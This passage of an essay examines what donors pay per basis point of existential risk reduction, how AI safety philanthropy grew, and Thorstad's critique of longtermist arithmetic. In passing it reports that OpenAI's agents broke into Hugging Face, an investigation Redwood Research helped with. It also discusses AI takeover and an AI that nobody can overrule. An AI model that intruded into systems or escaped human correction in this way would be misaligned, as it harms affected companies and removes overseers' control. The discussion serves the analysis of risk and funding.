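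He sets an upper limit by imagining the largest effort humanity could make against a threat less obvious than an approaching asteroid. Between 10 million and 100 million people would work on it for 5 to 50 years, at wages of $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. Thirty million people paid $60,000 a year for 17 years would cost about $30 trillion, or $3 billion per basis point. He would reject projects that cost more than roughly this, because humanity as a whole could not afford to solve the problem at that price. His limit is close to the $3.2 billion at which nets become the better buy, though the two calculations are unrelated. It is also uncertain, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion.

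### What AI safety research might cost

NunoSempere starts his estimate of what AI safety research achieves with the field as a whole. He guesses that it has lowered existential risk by 1 to 200 basis points, and assumes that 300 to 10,000 people have worked in it for an average of three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each. This gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. Only the salary range has much evidence behind it. He set the upper limit at 200 basis points because he felt sure the true effect was below 500, but SoGive's editors thought it might be higher than he allowed.

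His simulations give such a wide range of costs that the median is about $27 million per basis point, while the mean is about $94 billion. The mean is so high because the researchers achieve almost nothing in a few simulated cases, which makes each basis point extremely expensive.

A simpler case shows why that mean is a poor guide. Suppose $100 million is equally likely to buy 10 basis points or 0.01. The two prices per basis point are $10 million and $10 billion, which average about $5 billion. But the donor can expect to buy about five basis points, at $20 million each. A donor with a fixed sum should therefore divide it by the average number of basis points it could buy, which makes NunoSempere's figure about $7.4 million.

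*Microdooms Averted by Working on AI Safety* (2023) instead estimates the effect of adding one person to the field. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so a hundred of them make a basis point. In one of its models, 350 people work on AI safety, the ideal number is 100,000, and the field could lower the risk by 20 percentage points. Each newcomer achieves less than the one before, and the next career averts 49 microdooms, so two careers avert about one basis point. If each career lasts 30 years and costs $150,000 a year, averting a basis point costs about $9 million.

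The post describes its models as extremely naive, and they assume an existential risk from AI above 20%. The result also depends heavily on how many people already do this work. A logarithmic curve reproduces the figure of 49, but with 3,500 people in the field, the same curve gives a figure of 5, and the price rises to about $90 million.

Greaves and MacAskill's much more cautious assumption about AI safety spending implies a cost of $10 billion per basis point. NunoSempere also cites a Rethink Priorities model in which, under the default settings, spending $8 billion to $20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6%. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133 million to $333 million.

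The table sets these figures side by side. The last column divides each price by 800,000 present lives.

| Estimate | Price of a basis point | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| All donors' money divided by all the risk (NunoSempere) | $5.4 million | $7 |
| Two more AI safety careers in a field of 350 | $9 million | $11 |
| AI safety research, median (NunoSempere) | $27 million | $33 |
| Rethink Priorities' default settings, corrected | $133 million to $333 million | $170 to $420 |
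| Linch's answer, 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | $125 to $1,250 |
| SoGive's tentative standard | about $1 billion | $1,250 |
| Upper limit from a worldwide effort (NunoSempere) | $3 billion | $3,750 |
| Khorton's answer, 2021 | $3.5 billion | $4,400 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's assumption, 2021 | $10 billion | $12,500 |
| Open Philanthropy's last dollar, 2021 | $20 billion | $25,000 |

To include the 10¹⁴ future people, divide the last column by 12,500, which brings every entry to $2 or less. Larger estimates of the future population give stranger results. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* combines the median of several published bars, equivalent to about $460 million per basis point, with 1.4 × 10⁵² expected future lives. Each dollar then saves about 3 × 10³⁹ lives. The author once accepted such conclusions but now doubts them.

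### Ten times as good as malaria nets

Rethink Priorities calculated in 2023 how effective a project to reduce existential risk would have to be if donors counted only people who will live over the next 120 to 180 years. It treated two causes as roughly equal unless one did at least ten times as much good as the other, because its estimates were too imprecise to support finer distinctions. It found that a project does ten times as much good as the nets bought by the Against Malaria Foundation if $1 billion removes about 1.5 basis points of risk, or about $667 million per basis point.

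A rough check gives nearly the same answer. Eight billion people alive at any time over 150 years makes 1.2 trillion years of life. Then 1.5 basis points is worth

0.00015 × 1,200,000,000,000 = 180 million years,

or 180 years for every $1,000. Rethink Priorities credited the Against Malaria Foundation with about 19 healthy years per $1,000.

The researchers modelled twelve hypothetical projects, from cautious to wildly optimistic. On the most cautious assumptions, $1 billion removed 0.2 basis points of risk and did slightly less good than nets. Some of the more optimistic projects they still considered possible removed about 7 basis points and did around 40 times as much good as nets. By this measure, risk reduction would be more than 60 times as good as nets at Linch's $100 million per basis point, and about a third as good at Cotra's $20 billion. Whether a donor needs to count the far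 future to prefer AI safety to nets therefore depends on which of these prices is closest to the truth.

Projects to reduce existential risk compared less favourably when the same model included animals. If hens can suffer about as much as Rethink Priorities' own research suggests, campaigns against battery cages did more good in the model than any of these projects except the three that Rethink Priorities judged implausible.

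### Guesses without feedback

Researchers can test bed nets by giving them to some villages but not others and comparing deaths, but they can't run a similar trial on existential risk because there is only one world to observe. NunoSempere suggests comparing people who narrowly won a place on a research fellowship with people who narrowly missed one, which might show whether the fellowship leads to more research. Someone would still have to guess how many papers it takes to reduce existential risk by a basis point. He warns that estimators who push such calculations far enough may stop trusting their own results.

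Funders can do little to correct their guesses about a grant's effect from experience. If no catastrophe happens, they can't tell whether the grant helped, the danger was always small, or everyone was lucky. Even a catastrophe wouldn't show that the grant had failed, since it may still have lowered the odds.

Choosing the proposals with the highest estimates makes the errors worse, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose a hundred proposals would each remove exactly one basis point, but the estimates range from a tenth of a basis point to ten. A funder who picks the highest estimates will choose the proposals whose effects were most overestimated. Linch acknowledged that a fund could end up with grants that were supposed to save ten Earths between them, but replied that people who argue in words are just as prone to overestimating and are harder to catch. According to one commenter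 on the proposal, some funders thought less of ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster, because the cost-effectiveness estimates it published for its own work seemed too high.

Funders can easily count the same reduction in risk more than once. If a safety law needs a researcher to draft it, a campaigner to promote it and an official to support it, each of their funders can say that the law would have failed without its grant and claim the whole reduction. NunoSempere recommends scaling estimates down according to how many people a success requires.

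An average can also mislead someone who wants to know what the next grant will do. He calculated his own figures for AI safety research by dividing everything the field has spent by everything it may have achieved. The first few researchers may have found the most important ideas, so more money now might buy much less. A commenter on Linch's proposal calculated that at $1 billion per basis point, $100 billion would lower the risk by one percentage point. Linch answered that the first $10 billion might buy very good projects and the next billion much worse ones, and that some of the risk may be impossible to remove.

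Some safety work may have raised the risk. NunoSempere notes that members of the rationalist community, which did much to popularize worries about AI, helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their success attracted imitators who cared less about safety. Warning people that AI will be powerful enough to be dangerous also tells them that it will be powerful. He is unsure whether the field's overall effect has been good, and his price for AI safety research leaves out the possible harm.

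Rethink Priorities did account for the chance that a project backfires. Two of its twelve projects differed only in this chance. The first had a 90% chance of lowering the risk if it had any effect, and reduced the risk by an average of 1.6 basis points per $1 billion. The second had a 55% chance and reduced it by an average of 0.8. This difference would matter even more to a donor who minds making things worse more than he values making them better. In the researchers' calculations, even a slight aversion to making things worse made every project with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing.

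### What a basis point measures

The figure of 800,000 lives applies only to extinction. Linch's question counted any permanent loss of more than half of what humanity could have achieved, so a basis point of disempowerment had the same price as one of extinction. To someone who cares about the long-term future, the two may be almost equally bad. But disempowerment might cause no early deaths among people alive today, in which case a price of $125 a life would be meaningless.

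Preventing a survivable disaster counts toward basis points of existential risk only through the chance that humanity would never have recovered. A funder who scores grants in this unit has therefore ranked extinction above such disasters before looking at any project.

People also have different periods in mind. Cutting the risk of extinction this century by a basis point cuts the risk that humanity ever dies out by the same amount only if later risks are very small. SoGive considered a case where humanity could last another 800,000 years but faces Ord's one-in-six risk in every century. Humanity's chance of surviving all 8,000 centuries is then practically zero. Raising that chance to one in 10,000 would require cutting the risk to about 0.11% in every century. Most of the forum's respondents seem to have meant the risk this century, but few said so.

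The number of basis points a project removes also depends on the other extinction risks humanity faces. Suppose a project eliminates a 1% risk of extinction from engineered pandemics. If there are no other risks, the project cuts total risk from 1% to zero, or by 100 basis points. If AI is also 99% likely to kill everyone, and the two risks are independent, the project cuts total risk from 99.01% to 99%, or by one basis point. Humanity's chance of survival rises by the same proportion in both cases, from 99% to 100% in the first and from 0.99% to 1% in the second.

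The absolute figure is the right one for a donor maximizing expected value, since averting a pandemic is worth little if AI kills everyone anyway. But two donors who agree about everything to do with pandemics can still disagree a hundredfold about what pandemic work costs per basis point, because every other cause looks worse to a donor who is more certain that AI will be fatal. With Ord's 10% estimate for AI, the effect is small, and the pandemic project still removes 90 basis points.

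### How far grants relied on these prices

Funders seem to have based few grants on calculations like these. Linch wrote in 2022 that the grants and research questions he saw, including public grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, rarely came with a clear account of how they would reduce existential risk, and never with a numerical estimate of the reduction. NunoSempere reports that grant evaluators mostly relied on expert judgement and an unstated threshold, and that the Long-Term Future Fund spent around an hour on each grant.

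Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy's near-termist side used quantitative estimates far more than its long-termist side did. Near-termist staff could compare hundreds of problems, such as air pollution in India, by how many lives a dollar improved. Long-termist staff had chosen problems that perhaps ten people worked on, and they spent most of their effort persuading others that the problems were worth working on. The $20 billion estimate was meant to inform how much money the long-termist bucket could use, rather than which applicants should receive it.

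The estimates were weakest for AI, the main focus of longtermist spending. Linch intended the 0.01% Fund mainly for other areas because it was too unclear which work on AI safety or governance would help. Engineers can say what share of pandemics a better air filter might stop, but nobody had a comparable account of how a paper on the inner workings of neural networks would prevent an AI takeover.

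By December 2024, Linch was making a case to donors for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) that did not depend on a price per basis point. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (Linch, 2024) argued that the fund, unlike most others, supported safety researchers outside the big AI companies, helped talented people change careers, and gave money quickly to unusual ideas. When NunoSempere finally posted his thresholds, he said he probably would not do such work again because he no longer thought it worth the effort, given how funding institutions behave.

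## Where the money went and how far ethics explains it

Grantmakers seldom calculated the cost of reducing risk by a basis point, so their grants are the best evidence of what they valued. Most philanthropic money for AI safety has gone towards preventing the worst outcomes. A donor might fund this work for the sake of the trillions of people who could live later, but she might also fund it because she expects AI to kill her or because advisers she trusts recommend it.

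### What the main donors gave

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million across this work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that researches alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

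Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, about a third of it to AI, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A larger share went to long-term risks of every kind. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) cites a grants database in which nearly $490 million of roughly $840 million, or 58%, went to long-term and existential risk, compared with about $150 million for global health and development. The database seems to miss some grants, since its total is below Coefficient Giving's own, but the 58% is in line with the "at least 50%" in the 2018 plan.

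In 2026 Coefficient Giving also committed $1 billion to charities that GiveWell recommends, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts Coefficient Giving's expected giving for the year at $2 billion, about half of it for those charities. That half plus more than $1 billion for AI would exceed $2 billion before counting biosecurity or farm animals, so the figures probably cover different periods or come from different points in a fast-changing year.

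Jaan Tallinn gives much less, but his grants are public. In 2025 twelve advisers recommended that he give $34.33 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Of this, $9.71 million depends on the recipients raising matching money elsewhere. About $29 million was for AI and $2.6 million for biosecurity. The FTX Future Fund granted around $100 million in its nine months, according to the EA Forum, though not all of it was for AI. The Long-Term Future Fund probably gave about $3 million a year towards the end.

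Critics of the field publish much larger totals. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies groups that warn of AI catastrophe, had counted more than $1 billion from Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin. Her October 2026 total was $2.879 billion, but it combines money already spent, grants that advisers had only recommended, and projections. Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 to 2026, counted just as loosely, come to about $1.5 billion, two-thirds of which is its projection for 2026.

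A report by the Bull Moose Project claimed that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014 to all its causes, including malaria and farm animals, so the $5.9 billion is very unlikely to cover AI safety alone.

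### The money expected from AI companies

Anthropic's share listing has so far produced more forecasts than grants, because many employees cannot yet donate most of their shares. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together had about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, it would come to

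$370 billion × 0.10 = $37 billion a year.

Alexander Berger now speaks of roughly $40 billion a year if both companies list their shares. That is less than a tenth of all American philanthropy, but AI safety is a small field. If 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to it, the field would gain $1.85 billion a year, several times what Coefficient Giving committed to it in 2025.

The sum could also turn out much smaller. Most of this wealth is equity in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models safety researchers examine, so a fall in the companies' value would also cut the budget for outside scrutiny, as TNW points out. Redwood Research, for instance, had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving when it helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That grant came from a Facebook fortune, but a similar one in 2028 might come from shares in OpenAI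 or Anthropic.

### Money for present harms

A decade ago, individual gifts for the two kinds of work were similar in size. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which studies risks from advanced technologies. Two years later Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $10 million to start the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, a joint project of centres at MIT and Harvard, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

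In November 2023 ten large foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, together committed more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest. They wanted to protect democracy and civil rights, give workers a say in how employers use AI, and hold companies accountable for their systems. In October 2025 MacArthur and Omidyar Network led another group of ten in launching Humanity AI, which promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security.

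Humanity AI's $500 million comes to $100 million a year if spread evenly. That is less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025 and less than a tenth of what it projected for 2026. The comparison is rough, because some of Humanity AI's money will pay for education and the arts instead of work on harms. Its members also make ordinary grants to civil rights and labour groups, which may spend some of that money on AI without anyone recording it as AI funding.

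### What the other donors said about future generations

Sam Bankman-Fried stated the longtermist case most plainly. On the day the Future Fund opened, he wrote on Twitter that billions of people are alive today but "trillions of people" could live great lives if we leave a better world behind, as CryptoGlobe (2022) reported. The Future Fund (2022) described its purpose as improving humanity's long-term prospects. MacAskill was one of Beckstead's three colleagues at the fund.

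The fund's interests went well beyond extinction and included economic growth, better institutions and relations between great powers. When a reader asked about growth, the staff replied that they had a "more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI, but also thought growth was good from a longtermist point of view. Another reader asked why the announcement mentioned only humanity. The staff answered that animals count too, but that humanity's course is the main thing anyone can influence for the benefit of both.

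The Long-Term Future Fund stated a similar aim, to improve the long-term trajectory of civilization, chiefly by reducing catastrophic risks from AI and pandemics. So two of the main donors said they were acting for the sake of the far future, though the smaller one raised its money from many people who may have had other reasons for giving.

It is harder to tell how far longtermism explains Tallinn's giving. The podcast episode *Who's afraid of killer robots?* introduces him as a donor who wants to help people a million years from now, but that is the producers' description. In 2018 he traced his concern to an argument about AI systems that improve themselves, in which a laboratory accident produces a system nobody can turn off. He also said he had begun to give faster because he thought it quite likely that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI, so any money he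 kept could become worthless. Someone who cared only about people alive in 2018 could have given the same reasons. However, the fund that handles his grants exists to support the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, which is a longtermist aim.

He sometimes pays for other things. In 2020 he gave money to a technology company for a safety programme that did not focus on the existential threat, and Fortune (2020) gave this as one reason the gift was unusual.

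### What would a donor without longtermist views have done?

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal organization, argues that the debate about existential risk "did not arise organically" and that a well-funded network close to effective altruism shaped it. It adds that the movement's ideological foundations do not reflect a consensus in society. Donors' values may well have shaped the debate that much, but the amount they gave is not proof of it.

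A donor might care only about people alive today and think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 20 years. If $100 million spent on AI safety lowered that risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), it would save far more of those people, on average, than the same money spent on bednets, so she would fund AI safety first, just as a longtermist would. Unlike a longtermist, though, she would give more as the danger came closer, and if she became convinced that AI was safe, she would probably go back to malaria rather than look for another threat to the future. She would also care more than a longtermist about an AI disaster that killed a billion people, and less about the welfare of digital minds that may exist in 2150.

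Other explanations for the pattern do not depend on the donors' ethics or their forecasts. The table lists what one would expect to see if each explanation were the main one.

| Explanation | Expected signs |
|---|---|
| Longtermist ethics | Giving that starts while dangerous AI still seems decades away; grants for other things that shape the far future; little for malaria |
| Belief that AI takeover is likely soon | Giving that follows forecasts about AI, whatever donors think about future people |
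| Neglectedness | Early giving, then a retreat as other donors arrive |
| Advisers' networks | Similar grants from donors with different values, and different grants when the advisers change |
| Other foundations cover present harms | Safety donors who move into present harms wherever others leave gaps |

### Forecasts explain the increase better than the beginning

If Coefficient Giving meets its projection, its commitments to AI safety will have risen about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Forecasts for AI changed over those two years, but nothing in Coefficient Giving's public statements suggests that its donors changed their minds about future generations. It gives shorter timelines to transformative AI as a reason for urgency, citing rapid progress in AI and AI companies' fast revenue growth. It also set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few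 years. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which invited grant applications, likewise cited the chance of human-level AI within a decade and the harm that AI with the wrong goals might do to people.

Berger's change of mind is close to a controlled comparison, because his view of the technology shifted while his ethics, as far as his public remarks show, stayed much the same. He was sympathetic to longtermist ethics but at first doubted that his colleagues' work on AI was as important or as tractable as they believed. In his 2025 letter he wrote that each year he had half expected progress to slow down, and it had not.

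Forecasts explain only part of the increase. Good Ventures wanted to give more to every cause, so the budgets for global health and animal welfare grew too. There was also more safety work to fund. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, partly because more capable models had made safety experiments easier to run. Still, AI's share of the total seems to have risen from about a third to around half, which a larger budget alone would not explain.

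The early grants fit this explanation less well. In 2016 Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident likely. Yet a donor who counted only the living could have justified starting at that time. Suppose she took his minimum estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI, and gave it a 5% chance of killing everyone if it arrived. The expected loss is then

0.10 × 0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 40 million lives.

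Spending $30 million on bednets would save about 7,500 people, so spending the same amount on AI safety would match that if it removed one part in 5,000 of that risk. But hardly any philanthropists reasoned this way. The first large donor other than Musk had advisers who had spent years thinking about the value of future lives. Longtermism probably explains why they looked at such a remote danger so early, even though their conclusion did not strictly require longtermism.

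Ethics also shows in what some donors fund. The Future Fund's interest in growth and great-power relations makes sense for a donor trying to improve the whole future, but would be odd for one motivated by fear of imminent death. Macroscopic Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, gave about $30 million in 2025. According to its entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, it works on conflict between AI systems, misuse by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. Its past grants include one to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent extreme suffering in the future. Most of these causes would hold little interest for a donor who was only afraid of an AI takeover in 2030.

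The $1 billion for GiveWell's charities counts against a purely longtermist explanation. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the same money would do millions of times more good in AI safety, and Coefficient Giving was already finding large AI projects to fund. Its donors evidently give people alive now some weight that no calculation about the far future can override, which was the purpose of the worldview buckets.

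### Neglected problems and other people's money

Neglectedness was one of Karnofsky's original tests, and it explains the early funding well, since almost nobody else was paying for this work. But Coefficient Giving has sped up its spending as Anthropic's staff prepare to give billions, when it should be slowing down if neglectedness were still its main reason. It argues that organizations need time to hire and expand, so money today is worth more than money in two years, and that a larger field can use the new donors' funds well. That is a sensible reason to spend early, but a funder who cared mainly about filling gaps would also be planning which parts of the field to leave to others.

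Jacobin goes further and argues that AI safety no longer passes the test, because Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety company, has a market value of $1.5 trillion. But that figure is what investors think a business that sells AI is worth, and only a small part of the company's spending goes to safety research. The objection is stronger against funding technical work that AI companies would do anyway to improve their products. Jacobin's example is training models on human feedback, which made them more useful as well as better behaved.

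Safety donors' own statements give some support to the idea that they leave present harms to other foundations. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that job losses were somewhat less neglected than AI takeover. Berger told the news site Semafor, in the interview TNW describes, that Coefficient Giving does not fund more work within the United States because others already serve that area comparatively well. Governments, courts and companies' legal departments also deal with discrimination and fraud, while no comparable institutions deal with AI takeover.

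But a division of labour does not easily explain the amounts given over the past decade. Ten foundations together now offer about $100 million a year, and one safety donor commits ten times as much. If safety donors were dividing the work by need, some of them would probably have moved towards present harms by now, or at least explained why $100 million is enough. Coefficient Giving's call for research on AI and global health is a small step in that direction. Donors who rank takeover first for other reasons can easily cite the division of labour afterwards.

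### The advisers

Very few people decide where the money goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide will soon direct more than $1 billion a year, an average of at least $17 million to $33 million each. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

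Tallinn's process comes close to an experiment on how much the choice of adviser matters. Each adviser states how much good successive dollars would do at each applicant, and Tallinn states how much he values letting each adviser allocate money. Software combines these judgments, and Tallinn can adjust the result. In 2025 he added a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track, each with three advisers, to the existing Main Track, which had six. The organizers expected each new track to recommend $2 million to $4 million. The Fairness Track ended up with $1.8 million, about 5% of the total, and the Freedom Track with $13.99 million.

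The Fairness Track's three advisers chose differently. They recommended $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University and $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation, neither of which received anything from the other two tracks. They recommended nothing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of a possible AI takeover and received more than anyone else, just over $2 million. If the donor had relied on these three advisers alone, he would have supported a different set of groups that year, even though his values were the same.

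It is less clear why they had so little influence. Tallinn may have put a low value on their choices, or they may have seen less good in spending more on the applicants they had. Applicants who gave fairness as one of their aims received $14.31 million, or 42% of the total. That figure is a poor guide to how much Tallinn spent on harms such as discrimination, because applicants chose the label themselves and three-quarters of the money went to applicants who also claimed to promote freedom.

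Personal ties could also bias the results. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both sat on the Main Track, and their institute received $1.6 million. But the Main Track recommended only $46,000 of that, and the Freedom Track recommended nearly all the rest. What the advisers have in common probably matters more than any favours they do each other. According to Jacobin, the money mostly supports a self-selecting community of researchers and activists. That is at least a risk in a field with a few dozen grantmakers.

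The influence of the network in the early years is hard to separate from that of the ethics, because longtermism was one of the ideas that brought these people together. Beckstead advised Moskovitz and Tuna before he ran Bankman-Fried's fund, and he made much the same arguments to donors who had said very different things about future generations.

The network's tie to longtermism may be weakening as the field grows. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that many people now join AI safety because they care about AI, not because of effective altruism. Most of those she knows work on things like computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls, and she thinks only a loud minority put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50%. She is generalizing from people she knows, and people who put the risk at 5% could still rank extinction first. But if she is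 right about why they joined, the next generation of advisers will recommend much of the same work to donors without needing a view about the far future.

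## Objections to the arithmetic

The calculation behind strong longtermism multiplies a small cut in risk by the number of people who could live later. A critic can agree that those people matter as much as anyone alive and still reject the result, because it assumes that humanity will last long enough for them to be born, and fewer of them will be born if the future is more dangerous.

### What a safer century is worth

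In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad starts from a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

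Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. Getting through this century is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything after it, which adds up to v ÷ r. The programme raises the chance of getting through by f × r, so it gains

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

The gain does not depend on the size of the risk, r. If r is 20% and f, the fraction of it removed, is 1%, the risk falls to 19.8%. Humanity's chance of survival rises by 0.002 and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.01v. If r is 2%, the chance rises by only 0.0002, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.01v. Even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would gain only v, the value of one century.

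In this model, a fixed absolute cut in risk is worth less when the risk is higher, because high risk now implies high risk later, and people saved from one catastrophe will probably meet another. Most people would expect prevention to matter more when the danger is greater. But a cut of one basis point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 0.2% per century, and only 0.0005v when it is 20%.

Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $100 of AI safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion. In Thorstad's model, with 10 billion lives and a 20% risk of catastrophe per century, getting through this century is worth 50 billion lives. The $100 therefore saves 0.05 lives, twice as many as $100 of bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the number of future lives, it saves 4,000 times as many as bednets. Thorstad's model thus removes almost all of the advantage, and the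 rest depends on a guess about how much AI safety research achieves.

Thorstad tries several changes that might restore the larger figure, but the gains stay modest as long as the risk stays high. One change is to suppose that later centuries will be better than this one. If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gains 4.5 times the value of the present century. The same proportional cut to a 0.2% risk gains nearly 50,000 times that value. Another change is to suppose that people today can make every later century safer. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in all centuries at once gains only five-ninths of the present century's value.

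### A danger that passes

Many longtermists think that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. This view is called the time of perils hypothesis. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilizations on many worlds invent technologies that could destroy them, and that only some learn to control those technologies in time.

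Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls, and let S be the value of the safe future that follows. The programme now gains

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than f × v. The second comes from the greater chance of reaching safety, and it can be enormous. Take the same programme as before, with r at 20% and f at 1%. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, S is 9,999v and the gain is

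0.0036v + 0.0016 × 9,999v ≈ 16v,

which is 1,600 times the gain in the simple model, or 160 billion lives. The table gives the gain for other assumptions.

| Risk per century once the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16v | 0.09v | 0.04v | 0.01v | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 1.6v | 0.8v | 0.3v | 0.04v | 0.01v |
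| 0.01% | 16v | 8v | 2.7v | 0.3v | 0.01v |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The other will be safe only after surviving a year, which is nearly impossible, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

A fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a reduction by a factor of 2,000. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will reduce the risk by becoming wiser, but Thorstad finds few details in their accounts of how humanity would become wiser. He considers the example of greater unity, since a single country now has too little reason to protect the rest of the world, while a united humanity would take everyone's interests into account. But a country with 5% of the world's population would have only 20 times as much reason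 to act if it counted everyone's interests, and for India or China, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven.

Thorstad thinks an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner is among the best available for expecting the risk of catastrophe to fall. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. A society that spends its money well will therefore keep shifting its spending towards safety, and in Aschenbrenner's model this eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who fear extinction worry about new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And countries tend to spend too little on protecting the whole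 world, because each would prefer the others to pay.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for total existential risk. A colony on Mars would give little protection from a hostile superintelligence, and colonies far enough away to have years of warning are many centuries off.

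Carl Shulman, who wrote the cost-benefit chapter with Thornley, is more optimistic. According to *Duration of the time of perils*, he thinks the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilization to stop dangerous pathogens. But these forecasts depend on technologies that mostly do not exist yet, and one could just as easily forecast new weapons.

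### Why AI might end the danger

Thorstad sets aside one argument for the time of perils, that advanced AI might itself end the danger, because it raises too many questions for a single paper. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes the version common among people who work on AI risk. In this version, an aligned AI would not threaten humanity, and it would stop misaligned systems, deal with pandemics and other dangers, and help people spread beyond Earth.

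If this is right, longtermists have a reason to put AI ahead of other extinction risks. AI is the main danger, but building it safely could also lower the risk in every later century, while preventing a pandemic gets humanity through a single danger.

Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that the argument may need. For instance, the AI must be able to prevent wars between great powers, stay aligned indefinitely, and never fall under the control of someone who would misuse it. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each were 75% likely, the chance that they all hold would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because some premises may be unnecessary and others tend to be true together. For example, an AI that could stop every engineered pandemic could probably also stop a rival AI. Rethink Priorities still thinks it reasonable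 to give this version of the hypothesis a low probability.

The same report also raises the question of what people would have to give up to keep the risk near zero for thousands of years. Doing so might take constant surveillance, or an AI that nobody can overrule. Some people would call that permanent disempowerment.

### Three mistakes in counting future lives

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to well-known longtermist estimates. He thinks they treat a cut in this century's risk as a cut in the risk over all of history, leave out other dangers, and assume that the population will be as large as it could be.

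Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives is an example of the first mistake. His figure of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that humanity lasts a billion years, or 10 million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average risk per century below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. Even such a small cut would therefore require people to keep the risk that low for 10 million centuries, which no generation can compel later ones to do.

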